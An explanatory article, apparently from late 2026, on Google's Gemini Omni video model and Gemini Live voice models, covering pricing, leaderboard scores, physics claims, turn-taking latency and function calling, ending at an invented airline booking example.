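The mismatch is larger at 4K. At $12 per million tokens, $0.209 a second corresponds to about 17,400 tokens a second, so the limit would allow less than four seconds of video. Version 1.1 had the same problem at 4K, although its limit fitted a ten-second clip at 720p. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) put the 4K price at about nine times that of a 360p draft, or roughly $0.30 a second. Ten seconds would then take more than 170,000 tokens, about three times the limit of 57,920. Developers can use the token counts to predict a bill, but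 not a clip's maximum length.

ModelIndex.ai's page can also mislead readers, because it lists the output price as $9 per million tokens, which is the price for text. At that rate, a 15-second video clip would cost $0.78, but the actual charge is $1.04.

### Who can use it

Google's consumer apps do not charge by the second. At the May launch, Google treated its three paid plans, AI Plus, Pro and Ultra, alike. Access to version 1.2 is less even:

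| Where | Who has access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Ultra subscribers first | 15-second clips; Google has given no date for Plus and Pro |
| Flow | Free users and subscribers | Free users can direct scenes and edit over several turns, but may not get every feature |
| Google Vids | Free users and subscribers | 15-second clips at no extra cost |
| Google Ads | Advertisers | For producing video advertisements in large numbers |
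| Gemini API | Paying developers | No free tier |
| Google Cloud | Businesses | Customers can reserve capacity |

YouTube is missing from the list of products in 杨's account of the November launch, so its users may still have an older version.

Dora (2026) tested the original model in Flow and explained in *Omni Flash Pricing 2026* that the number of credits Flow deducts for each video depends on its length. Free users could make two videos a day in June, according to the technology site Nokiapoweruser. At that rate, the four drafts, the new clip and the three edits in the advertisement above would take four days, if each edit counts as a video.

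Developers have paid for every token since June. The first two versions also lacked the discount Google gives on many other Gemini models for batches of work that can wait. Adi found the same prices for version 1.1 on the Gemini API and Google Cloud. With version 1.2, Google doubled the number of requests paying developers can send in a given time. It also began to sell provisioned throughput, which it had not offered for version 1.1 in the Gemini API. A company reserves this capacity in advance so that heavy demand from other customers does not slow its work.

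According to its guide to version 1.1, Google did not let developers edit or extend uploaded videos for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Those users could still edit and extend clips that Omni had made.

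## How Gemini Omni compares with other video models, and how well it handles physics

Most comparisons of video models use votes, because there is no correct answer to check a generated clip against. The best-known ranking is Arena (2026). Visitors to the site see two clips that unnamed models made from the same request, and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* is part of a rival set of rankings that now uses votes from screened evaluators. Both sites convert the votes into Elo scores, which were devised to rate chess players.

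### From votes to scores

The gap between two Elo scores gives the share of votes that model A should win against model B, leaving out ties:

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Equal scores mean 50%. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Chess federations adjust scores after each game or tournament. Arena computes all its scores together with a method called the Bradley-Terry model, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains for one of the site's other boards. Each model has a strength, s, and

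P(A wins) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

A program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts each strength s into a score of 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. This produces the same curve as Elo's formula, but the order of the votes no longer matters.

The constant is arbitrary, so only score gaps within one board are meaningful. Artificial Analysis fixes Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, at 1,000 on its image-to-video board. Its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* used a different model as the fixed point in early summer. A score of 1,510 on Arena therefore can't be compared with 1,132 on Artificial Analysis.

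### The June lead over Veo 3.1

Omni entered Arena's text-to-video board in June 2026 with 1,527 points, while Google's older Veo 3.1 had 1,369. Agentpedia (2026), a website about AI tools, copied both figures from the board of 10 June. The gap is 158 points:

10^(158 ÷ 400) = 2.48, and 2.48 ÷ 3.48 = 71%

Omni should therefore have won about 71 of every 100 votes against Veo that picked a winner. It had received only 2,649 votes by then, and Arena marked its rank as preliminary. The margins of error were ±14 points for Omni and ±11 for Veo. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap between their scores is √(14² + 11²), or about 18 points, which puts Omni's expected share of those votes between 69% and 73%.

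Later figures support a lead of about this size. On a copy of Arena's own board from around September, Google had the top two places, with 1,515 and 1,511 points. The copy lists developers rather than models, but the second entry had nearly 22,000 votes and was presumably the original Omni Flash. Google's next entry, presumably a version of Veo, had 1,364 points. With a lead of 147 points, Omni Flash should win 70% of votes between the two.

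Omni also scored higher than Veo 3.1 on Artificial Analysis. Veo 3.1 had 1,094 points before Omni joined, and Omni had 1,245 in August, according to invideo's *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026). The scores come from different dates, so the gap of about 150 points is approximate.

### Standings in late 2026

Veo 3.1 was no longer among the leaders by the autumn. Omni's main rivals were Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance; H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax; Alibaba's Wan; Kling; and FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs.

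The table gives the most recent standing for each task. Some figures come from pages that copy the leaderboards, including LLM Reference's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash* and Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena*. The editing results date from the summer, before Google released version 1.2. All Artificial Analysis scores are for video with sound.

| Ranking | Date (2026) | First place | Omni's place | Source |
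|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text-to-video | 9 November | Not named | Omni 1.1: second of 50, 1,513 ±15 | LLM Reference |
| Arena, image-to-video | 1 December | Omni 1.2: 1,510 | First of 51 | Arena |
| Arena, editing | 29 June | Seedance 2.0: 1,377 ±12 | Original: second of 7, 1,347 ±16 | Agentpedia |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video | 6 August | Original Omni: 1,243 ±7 | First; MiniMax H3 had 1,238 ±9 | Atlas Cloud |
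| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video | Autumn | MiniMax H3: 1,140 ±16 | Omni 1.1: fourth of 23, 1,132 ±17 | Artificial Analysis |
| Artificial Analysis, editing | August | Wan 3.0: 1,189 ±7 | Original: 1,123 ±5 on 6 August | Atlas Cloud, Atlas Cloud |

In image-to-video, Omni 1.2 leads Kling 4.0 by only 12 points, which means it should win about 52% of votes between them. H3 and Seedance 2.5 follow at 1,495. The December board doesn't list margins of error, but Omni 1.1 had a margin of about ±10 on the same board in September, after 3,734 votes, according to LLM Reference. If the newer models have similar margins, a 12-point lead could be due to chance.

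The same is true on Artificial Analysis, where the margins of the first seven models overlap, so Omni 1.1 could rank anywhere from first to seventh.

MindStudio reported in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash* that version 1.1 led Arena's text-to-video leaderboard after its August release. By 9 November, it was second. The new leader may have been Omni 1.2, which Google had released four days earlier, or the original Omni, which had been only four points behind version 1.1.

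Editing is Omni's weakest category in these rankings, although it is the feature Google advertises most. In June, Omni was 30 points behind Seedance 2.0 on Arena. On Artificial Analysis, H3 led Omni by nine points in early August, and then Wan 3.0 took first place, 66 points ahead of Omni. A 66-point lead means that Wan gets about 59% of the votes when the two are compared.

Runway, the American company whose tools many professional editors use, does badly on all of Arena's boards. Its best text-to-video entry had 1,224 points in the autumn, so the original Omni would be expected to win 84% of votes against it. Runway's Gen-4 Turbo was 50th of 51 in image-to-video in December, but it is a 2025 model.

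Google's updates have brought steady, modest gains. On the image-to-video board, the original Omni has 1,466 points, version 1.1 has 1,488 and version 1.2 has 1,510, so voters should prefer the newest version to the first about 56% of the time. Omni 1.2 is also cheap for its rank, with a median cost per video of $0.70 according to Arena, compared with $1.54 for Kling 4.0 and $2.31 for Seedance 2.5.

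### Why two rankings can disagree

In the spring, Seedance 2.0 led Arena's text-to-video and image-to-video leaderboards. Over the same period, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led three of four categories on Artificial Analysis, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

Sound explains part of this. Artificial Analysis ranks video with and without sound separately. In early summer, HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points in silent text-to-video, so it would be expected to win 62% of votes between the two. With sound, they tied at 1,211.

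Anyone can vote on Arena, while Artificial Analysis uses only its own evaluators for clips with sound. Its ratings of silent clips still include public votes from before 2026.

The choice of prompts may matter more than either. An Elo score represents a model's strength as a single number, but a model can be good at dialogue and poor at fight scenes. Suppose Omni beats Seedance in 60% of votes on dialogue prompts and 40% on action prompts. If 70% of the prompts are dialogue and the rest are action, Omni wins 54% of all votes and leads by 28 Elo points. If 70% are action, it trails by 28. This 56-point swing, with no change to either model, is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's December image-to-video board. Artificial Analysis is preparing a new version of its image-to-video ranking with different prompts.

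The voting method can change the rankings greatly. On a third site, voters see four clips and choose the best and worst. LLM Stats' *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* (2026) reported that Kling v3 led there in June, followed by LTX-2 Fast, which ranked 21st of 23 on Artificial Analysis at about the same time.

### What votes on short clips miss

The median Omni 1.2 video on Arena costs $0.70, the price of ten seconds at 720p, so most voters have probably not judged the 15-second clips that were version 1.2's main new feature. A vote on one short clip also cannot measure whether a character looks the same after four edits or in the next scene.

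Voters judging video edits can overlook damage outside the part the user wanted to change. *VEFX Bench*, which has 5,049 annotated examples from ten editing systems, scores this separately as "edit exclusivity". Its other two scores measure whether the system followed the instruction and whether the result looks clean. Kling o3 Omni, which is unrelated to Google's model, came first with 3.057. A Kling o3 model ranked fifth on Arena's editing board in June, but the two rankings cover different sets of systems.

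Attractive clips can also be wrong. The AI company K-Dense tested Omni Flash on scientific video in nine areas, including text, editing over several turns and physical accuracy. It warned that "a beautiful mistake is worse than an obvious mistake", because people are less likely to notice the beautiful one. An animation of a cell dividing, for example, might win a vote even if it shows the wrong number of chromosomes.

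### Google's own evaluations

Besides image generation, the test results that Google DeepMind promised in May were to cover video editing and making video from text, images and references. DeepLearning.AI summarised Google's results in *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* after the API opened. Human raters compared Omni with other models on three sets of examples:

| Task | Examples | Result for Omni Flash |
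|---|---|---|
| Video editing | 504 | First for overall preference and for following instructions |
| Text-to-video, on Meta's public MovieGenBench | 1,003 prompts | First for both |
| Image-to-video, on VBench I2V | 355 pairs of image and text | Tied for first with Grok Imagine Video and Kling |

These sets are large enough to show clear differences but not small ones. If raters gave one decisive vote per example and split almost evenly, the margin of error would be about ±3 percentage points for 1,003 prompts, ±4 for 504 and ±5 for 355. So a tie on the image-to-video set could hide a real difference of a few points.

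DeepLearning.AI noted that most of Google's figures came from the company's own comparisons on internal benchmarks. Omni also ranked first in text-to-video on Arena in June, but Arena's voters preferred Seedance 2.0 for editing. Google's first place in editing would be consistent with that if Google left Seedance out of its comparison, but DeepLearning.AI's summary names only Grok Imagine Video and Kling among the rivals, so it doesn't settle the question. The summary also gives no results for references or image generation, the other two abilities on Google DeepMind's list.

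### Does Omni reason about what happens next?

Google claims that Omni does more than make clips people like. In *隆重推出 Gemini Omni*, the Chinese edition of the launch post, Google says the model reasons about what should happen next. On its product page, Google DeepMind credits Omni with "an intuitive understanding of forces like gravity, kinetic energy, and fluid dynamics" and illustrates this with a marble rolling quickly along a chain-reaction track.

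The marble clip is weak evidence that Omni handles physics well, because the internet has many videos of marble runs and a model could produce a convincing one after learning only what they look like. In most of those videos the marble reaches the end of the track, so a better test would use a track where it should not. For example, a marble that starts from rest at a height of 30 centimetres does not have enough energy to get over a hill 40 centimetres high, so it should slow down, stop and roll back. If Omni sent it over the hill, the model would be reproducing the usual look of such videos rather than following the physics.

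Even a correct result would not show which part of the system found the answer. In Omni's "thought" step, a language model might work out in words that the marble rolls back, leaving the video generator only to draw it. That would be reasoning about what happens next, but it would not show that the generator had learned mechanics.

Google DeepMind researchers faced this problem when they tested Veo 3 for *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025). They gave it pictures of mazes and asked for videos of the solution. With ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Because a language model rewrites prompts for Veo, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve some of the key tasks from the image alone, and it could not do so reliably. This suggests that the solutions did not come from the language model alone.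 A test of Omni would need the same control, with a newer Gemini model.

### Measuring physics

The best-known physics test for video models also came from Google DeepMind. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical events twice from three angles, including falling dominoes and liquids being poured. Each model received the opening of a clip and had to generate the next five seconds. The researchers then compared where, when and how much things moved in the real and generated videos. They defined a score of 100% as the agreement between two real takes of the same event, since even real events vary a little.

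The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10%, although its clips were the hardest for an AI judge to distinguish from real footage. A video can therefore look real while its physics is wrong, so a high Arena ranking does not show that a model handles physics well. But the models in that study are now at least two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to Omni's performance.

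Newer benchmarks break physics into more parts. *PVBench* (October 2026) tests text-to-video and image-to-video generation on 46 dimensions in seven domains, including geometry, materials, motion and conservation laws. Many earlier benchmarks used an AI model to judge a clip's realism, whereas *PVBench* also measures the objects in the clip. For example, software could track a thrown ball from frame to frame and check whether its path curves as gravity requires. The researchers compared their automatic scores with human judgments.

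*RoboProbe* (2026) shows why measurements may be safer than AI judges. It concerns robot world models, which generate video of what a robot's next action would do. Its 891 videos include real footage and the output of five generators, and it covers five kinds of fault: false contact, objects that vanish, solid things that pass through each other, robots that change shape, and objects that change shape. The researchers compared their own detector with Gemini on the generated videos. The table gives four of the five results. Its last column gives the share of positive cases, which is roughly what random guessing would score.

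| Type of fault | *RoboProbe*'s detector | Gemini | Share of positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 0.824 | 0.636 | 0.352 |
| Persistence | 0.855 | 0.709 | 0.201 |
| Solidity | 0.583 | 0.384 | 0.174 |
| Object deformation | 0.788 | 0.707 | 0.308 |

Gemini does better than chance on all four but is weak on solidity. This weakness is relevant to Google's claim that Omni draws on Gemini's understanding of the world. If Gemini often misses one solid object passing through another in a video, it would be an unreliable check for the same mistake in Omni's clips. However, the result concerns robot videos, and spotting such mistakes is a different task from generating video without them.

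### A model of the world, or learned appearance?

Researchers disagree about what good video prediction shows. On one view, a network that predicts video well must have learned something about how the world works, because it cannot memorise every possible scene and it is more efficient to represent depth, speed and solidity once and reuse them across scenes. The maze results support this view, because nobody trained Veo 3 to solve mazes.

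The opposing view is that these networks learn how events usually look and fit each new scene to similar ones from training. Kang and colleagues tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) by training video models on simulations of simple shapes moving and colliding under known laws. The models were nearly perfect on cases like those in training but failed outside that range, and making them larger did not fix this. When a new case resembled different training examples in different ways, the models tended to match colour first, then size, speed and finally shape, even though colour has no role in the physical laws.

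Supporters of the first view can reply that Kang's models learned from a tiny artificial world, while commercial models learn from an enormous variety of footage. The same study offers some support for this reply, since its models made far fewer errors on new combinations of shapes after training on a wider range of combinations. Supporters can also argue that a model of the world can be partial or inaccurate, since people have one despite their mistaken ideas about physics.

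Sceptics answer that variety makes the two explanations harder to distinguish. The more footage a model has seen, the fewer situations are new to it, and the better it can do by only copying appearances. Unusual cases such as the 40-centimetre hill are therefore more informative than another ordinary marble run.

From the evidence, Omni probably represents some regularities of motion well enough to produce familiar events. Google makes the stronger claim that Omni reasons about what comes next, but supporting that would require controlled tests on unfamiliar events.

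### Known failures

In the May model card, Google DeepMind admitted weaknesses in keeping everything consistent through edits, generating complex motion and rendering text accurately. Outside testers found problems in all three areas. Most tested the original model, some before developers had access to it, so version 1.2 may do better.

**Consistency.** The website Definable found that characters and scenes stayed consistent for about three rounds of editing. One reviewer in Agentpedia's collection had trouble sooner, when changing a clip's visual style made the person in it look like someone else. Several creators who gave Gemini Omni and Seedance 2.0 identical prompts preferred Seedance for keeping faces the same, according to BestHub's *Is Google I/O’s Biggest Winner Not Google?*, which relays a round-up by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart.

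**Motion.** Definable found that gravity, fluids and chain reactions looked more coherent in Omni than in older video models, and counted physics among the model's strengths. Omni handled fast human action less well. The creators in Machine Heart's round-up complained of slow martial arts and blurry splashes.

Agentpedia also describes two stunt tests by the creator Alpha Mom, who ranked Omni second to Seedance 2.0 in both. For a jump from a bridge, Omni needed seven attempts to produce a usable clip and Seedance needed four. The creator wrote that Omni's "physics and action logic are clearly off". In the other test, which featured an adventure heroine, Omni handled the stunts and physics well, but its footage looked slightly slowed down. Two prompts from one person are too few to rank the models, but the mixed result suggests that Omni's success depends heavily on the scene.

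The video company invideo made more than 30 test clips for *What is Gemini Omni Flash and what can it do?* (2026). Its team had trouble with camera angles, several speakers in the same shot, and stop-motion, where the frame rate was unsteady.

Google says Gemini Omni is good at rendering text and gives the alphabet video as an example, but Definable found that signs, labels and subtitles came out badly. Both could be true, since a single large letter on a slip of paper is much easier to draw than the small print on a bottle.

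## How the live models hold a spoken conversation

There are two main ways to build a voice assistant. A **cascade** uses one program to turn the caller's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a speech synthesiser to read the reply aloud. A **direct** speech model, also called a native audio model, takes in sound and produces sound itself. Google's Live models are direct speech models.

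Companies sell both. In July 2026, Deepgram's standard voice agent used Deepgram's Nova-3 to recognise speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to write replies and Deepgram's Aura-2 to speak them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*. Cartesia and Inworld built their cascades around Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google text model.

### What a transcript loses and what a cascade keeps

The language model in a cascade receives only words. "You moved my appointment" can be a question, a complaint or a thank-you, and the difference is often in the intonation. A transcript also omits pace, sighs and long hesitations, and it usually puts overlapping speech into separate lines, one after another. A direct model can use all of these cues. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting for some Live models, called affective dialog, that adapts the style of the reply to the caller's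 expression and tone.

A cascade has practical advantages, though. The reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so a company can check it for a wrong price or a forbidden promise. Engineers can see which stage made a mistake and replace one part without changing the others. When Google redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model, a cascade that still uses 2.5 Flash gets a new language model but keeps its voice.

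The Live models reply only in audio. Developers can request transcripts of both sides of a conversation, but the transcript can arrive in the same message as the sound. A company that wants to check the words before the user hears them has to hold back the audio, which adds delay.

Listeners sometimes prefer a cascade to a direct model. On a September copy of the Arena leaderboard, which ranks voice agents by users' votes after live calls, a cascade from the voice company ElevenLabs was fifth of 21, ahead of several direct models from OpenAI and Amazon. The other two cascades were 12th and 19th.

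### One exchange, step by step

Suppose someone phones a dental practice and says, "I'd like a check-up on Tuesday … at half past nine", pausing for 0.6 seconds after "Tuesday".

The practice's software keeps a connection to Google's server open for the whole call. It sends the caller's voice in small pieces as the caller speaks, so the server has most of a sentence before the caller finishes it. The software sends 16,000 two-byte measurements of the sound, or 32 kilobytes, per second.

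**Deciding that the caller has finished.** A voice activity detector on the server separates speech from silence. When it detects speech, it also keeps a little of the preceding sound so that the first syllable isn't cut off. It then waits for a silence long enough to count as the end of the turn. Google's default is about 0.8 seconds, so the pause after "Tuesday" doesn't end the turn. If the developer had lowered the limit to 0.2 seconds to get faster answers, the server would have ended the turn at "Tuesday", and the model would have received the request in two fragments. Google recommends 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and warns that shorter limits make transcripts and replies worse.

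Developers can also let the phone or computer detect the end of speech and signal it to the server, which then skips its own wait. This is faster, but a detector that reacts too soon cuts people off.

**The reply.** The model generates speech in pieces, and the caller hears the first piece before the rest arrive. The developer chooses the voice, but the model chooses the language. An optional setting lets the model stay silent when what it hears is irrelevant, such as when the caller turns to speak to a child.

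**Interruption.** If the caller says "Actually, make it Wednesday" while the model is listing free slots, the detector registers speech, and the server cancels the rest of the reply and any pending requests to other software. The practice's software must then stop playback and discard any queued audio.

Google's conversation history includes whatever the server had already sent. If the software had received "The last free slot is at noon" but not yet played it, the history would include a sentence the caller never heard. Later replies could refer to the noon slot as if the caller knew about it.

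The harder problem is telling interruptions from backchannels, the linguistic term for sounds like "mm-hmm" and "yeah" that people make to show they are following. A model that stops at each one is tiring to talk to. A detector that only separates speech from silence can't tell "mm-hmm" from "no, wait", so the system also has to consider what the sound means.

### Where the delay comes from

Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (2009) and found that people typically answer a question about 0.2 seconds after it ends. That is too little time to start preparing an answer only once the question is over, so listeners predict how the sentence will end and plan their reply while the other person is still talking.

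A system that waits for silence can't do this. The numbers below are illustrative, for a cascade that starts speaking as soon as it has the first few words of its reply:

| Stage | Illustrative delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting through silence to confirm that the caller has finished | 0.50 s |
| Completing the transcript | 0.15 s |
| Writing the first words of the reply | 0.35 s |
| Synthesising the first sound | 0.15 s |
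| Sending data over the network in both directions | 0.10 s |
| **Total** | **1.25 s** |

The total is about six times the usual human gap. A direct model replaces the three middle stages, which take 0.65 seconds here. If it produced its first sound in 0.39 seconds, the total would fall to 0.99 seconds. The half-second wait in the first row, to be sure that the caller has finished, is already two and a half times the human gap, so even an instant model would seem a little slow if it waited that long.

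One way around this is a full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at the same time and can learn when to start speaking instead of waiting for a fixed length of silence. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, released an early one, Moshi, in 2024, but it scores only 4.4% on Artificial Analysis' test of spoken reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-Live, described in DeepLearning.AI's *One model talks, another one thinks*, pairs a full-duplex voice model with a separate reasoning model, so the conversation can continue while the reasoning model works on harder problems.

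### The three current models

Google's two September models divide the work similarly. Gemini 3.8 Live is the default for voice agents that must respond quickly, and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is for calls that need more reasoning. Both can keep talking while other software carries out a task and can acknowledge a request early with a phrase such as "let me check that", according to Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*. At launch they handled 97 languages and could switch between them mid-conversation.

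Reasoning takes time because the model has to generate extra tokens that the caller never hears. Developers could set how much Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the preview model from March, reasoned. On the highest setting, it answered 95.9% of spoken reasoning questions correctly but took 2.98 seconds to start speaking, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. On the lowest, it answered 70.5% correctly and took 0.96 seconds.

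Developers set the thinking level in the configuration they send when a call's connection opens:

| Model | Thinking levels | How it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March) | Minimal, low, medium, high; minimal by default | More reasoning makes the caller wait longer |
| Gemini 3.8 Live (September) | None; developers must leave the setting out | In short stretches interleaved with the conversation |
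| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (September) | Low, medium, high | In the background while the conversation continues |
| Gemini 4 Live (December) | Adjustable | Developers match the level to the difficulty of the task |

Extended Thinking reasons in the background, so it may still be working on a question after it stops speaking. An app that disconnects at the first silence could lose the answer, so Google provides a separate status signal that shows whether the model is busy or idle. Developers can also request written summaries of the reasoning, which restore some of the visibility that a cascade offers.

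Gemini 4 Live brings the two uses back into one model, and Google advertises mainly its speed.

### The 0.39-second figure

Google says Gemini 4 Live produces its first audio in 0.39 seconds, more than three times faster than 3.8 Live (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*). Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives the same figure and lists Gemini 4 Live as the second-fastest model. The site had measured 1.18 seconds for 3.8 Live, which is 3.03 times as long, so Google's comparison seems to rest on these measurements.

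Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines time to first audio as the average time a model takes to generate its first audio token on a set of recorded reasoning questions. One question is whether a person who takes ten steps, turns around, takes four steps and then six more, and turns around again is back at the start.

The Gemini 4 Live entry is for the high thinking level. At that level, 3.1 Flash Live took three seconds to respond, so Google has greatly reduced how much reasoning delays a reply, at least its first sound. It has also reversed a slowdown in its direct speech models. The 2025 version without extra reasoning took 0.63 seconds, 3.1 Flash Live took 0.96 at its lowest thinking level, and 3.8 Live took 1.18.

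But the first sound need not be part of the answer. A model that says "let me check that" after 0.39 seconds and solves the problem three seconds later would get the same score as one that starts its answer after 0.39 seconds. Google already offered such filler phrases with the 3.8 models.

The 0.39-second figure may also leave out the silence the model waits for before it treats the caller's turn as finished. Google's guide to the earlier Live models gives a default of 0.8 seconds for that wait, more than twice the whole figure. If the wait is left out, and Google has not changed how Gemini 4 Live detects the end of a turn, a caller on the default setting would hear nothing for about 1.2 seconds.

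Measured delays can also change without a new model. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gave 2.33 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort, while Artificial Analysis listed 1.14 seconds for it in November. The DeepLearning.AI article puts the longest comfortable delay in real-time conversation at about half a second. Gemini 4 Live responds faster than that, which no version of 3.8 Live did.

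### Camera, screen and visual replies

The Live models can also process pictures from a camera or a shared screen. An app sends these along with the sound, at most one frame per second under Google's October rules. That is enough to read a label or follow someone assembling a shelf, but a quick hand movement can happen between frames and be missed. Pictures also use up a session faster. Google limits sessions to two minutes with video and 15 minutes with sound alone, although developers can extend both.

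With ordinary video input, the user asks about what the camera shows. Gemini 4 Live adds "proactive video". With the user's permission, the model follows the camera or screen and speaks up when the picture changes, according to TMTPost's *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒*. A cook could ask to be told when a pan of milk starts to rise. Deciding when to speak is harder in this mode because the model can't use the end of a user's sentence as a cue and has to judge which of many small changes in the picture matter to the user.

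In Search Live, the spoken mode of Google Search, Gemini 4 Live generates simple visuals in real time to accompany its spoken answers. A user can glance at a list of opening hours, for example, instead of remembering it.

### Where the models run

Search Live received its first direct speech model in December 2025, when Xu and Sainath announced an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. The technology journalist Li (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* that in September 2026 Extended Thinking became the model behind Gemini Live, the voice mode of the Gemini app, and also came to Gmail and the note-taking app Keep.

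Google began replacing these models with Gemini 4 Live on 2 December:

| Where | What users get |
|---|---|
| Gemini app | Voice conversation, with new voices in local accents from six countries, including India and Brazil |
| Search Live | Spoken answers with visuals; still rolling out in early December |
| Antigravity, Google's programming tool | Voice conversation while coding |
| Samsung's smart glasses | Hands-free conversation, from 10 December |
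| Google AI Studio and the Live API | Preview access for developers, with more than 2,000 preset voices |

Developers can also replicate a custom voice, which raises questions of consent.

### How the models compare with their rivals

Artificial Analysis tests spoken reasoning by playing each model 1,000 questions in synthetic voices. Its "conversational dynamics" test measures how often a model waits through a pause, takes its turn, responds to an interruption and keeps talking when the user says "mm-hmm". To measure preference, it pays participants to phone two unnamed models with the same task, such as ordering pizza or asking about pool hours, and choose the better call. The table gives the results for mid-November, before Google released Gemini 4 Live. The last column shows the cost of the reasoning test per hour of question audio.

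| Model | Spoken reasoning | Conversational dynamics | Preference (Elo) | First audio | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 96.1% | 1,074 | 1.18 s | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 97.7% | 91.9% | 966 | 1.35 s | $3.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 71.3% | 72.3% | 1,089 | 0.96 s | $1.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 96.6% | 74.3% | 1,062 | 2.99 s | $1.75 |
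| OpenAI GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 90.1% | 94.9% | 1,027 | 1.34 s | $5.83 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 89.0% | 97.3% | 1,037 | 1.24 s | $4.47 |
| SpaceXAI Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 1,059 | 0.81 s | $4.80 |
| Phonic 1 (high) | 98.9% | Not listed | 1,012 | 0.61 s | $4.20 |
| Alibaba Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2% | 98.4% | 798 | 1.54 s | $4.42 |

Google has made its clearest progress in turn-taking. Its previews from September and December 2025 scored 30.3% and 44.0% for conversational dynamics, while 3.8 Live scored 96.1%, tying for sixth among 37 models. It was by far the cheapest model in the table, costing about a seventh as much as GPT-Live-1 with Astra.

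The reasoning test no longer separates the best models. Artificial Analysis introduced it in *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) to find out whether the simpler design of direct speech models weakened their performance. By 23 November 2026, a model from China's Ant Group had reached 99.8%, according to *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' ranking. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error near 98% is about ±1 point, so Extended Thinking's 97.7% is hardly distinguishable from Grok's 98.5%. The questions are also clean synthetic recordings whose answers depend only on the words, so the test doesn't measure a direct model's main advantage, hearing how someone speaks.

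People's preferences do not follow the scores for reasoning or conversational dynamics. The most popular model, 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal level, has the worst results in the table for both. Participants would be expected to prefer 3.8 Live to the more capable Extended Thinking in about 65% of votes. Most of the Arena's tasks are simple errands, where deeper reasoning has little chance to help.

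Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) that preference generally rises as delay falls, and suggested that quick responses make for better conversation. Results for the two settings of 3.1 Flash Live suggest that the effect is modest. On reasoning questions, the high setting takes two seconds longer to start speaking than the minimal one, yet it trails by only 27 Elo points, equivalent to winning 46 votes in 100 against it. The margin of error on each score was about 30 points in September, so even that gap could be due to chance. The high setting may also reason less, and so start sooner, on simple requests such as ordering a pizza. Natural-sounding speech, which Artificial Analysis also noticed in popular models, may matter as much as speed.

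Artificial Analysis combines reasoning, preference and two measures of how well a model completes tasks into one index. When Extended Thinking launched in September, it set a record of 82.6 on this index. By mid-November it was fourth, behind Phonic 1 at 87.1, Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9 and GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 83.2. Gemini 4 Live has since overtaken all three on speed. The only faster model in the ranking, Raon SpeechChat from the South Korean games company Krafton, starts speaking after 0.04 seconds but answers 57.5% of the reasoning questions correctly.

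## How the voice models take actions, and how often they succeed

A Live model has to use other software to change a flight or look up an order, which it does through function calling. A company describes the operations its software can carry out, and the model sends a structured request when it needs one. Google's Live models for conversation support function calling, but its translation model, 3.5 Live Translate, does not, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate*.

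### Moving a flight, message by message

Suppose Nora Byrne phones an airline to move her Friday flight to Lisbon. The airline is invented and the messages are slightly simplified, but their field names come from Google's Live API.

Before the call, the airline's developer declares three functions: `find_booking`, `search_flights` and `change_flight`. The declaration of `change_flight` might look like this:

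```json
{
  "name": "change_flight",
  "description": "Moves a booking to another flight. Use only after the passenger has agreed to the flight and the fee.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "OBJECT",
    "properties": {
      "booking_reference": {"type": "STRING"},
      "new_flight": {"type": "STRING"},
      "fee_agreed_eur": {"type": "NUMBER"}
    }
  }
}
```

The model uses the description to decide when to call the function. But the description cannot enforce that timing, so a model that misreads the conversation can still send the request too early.

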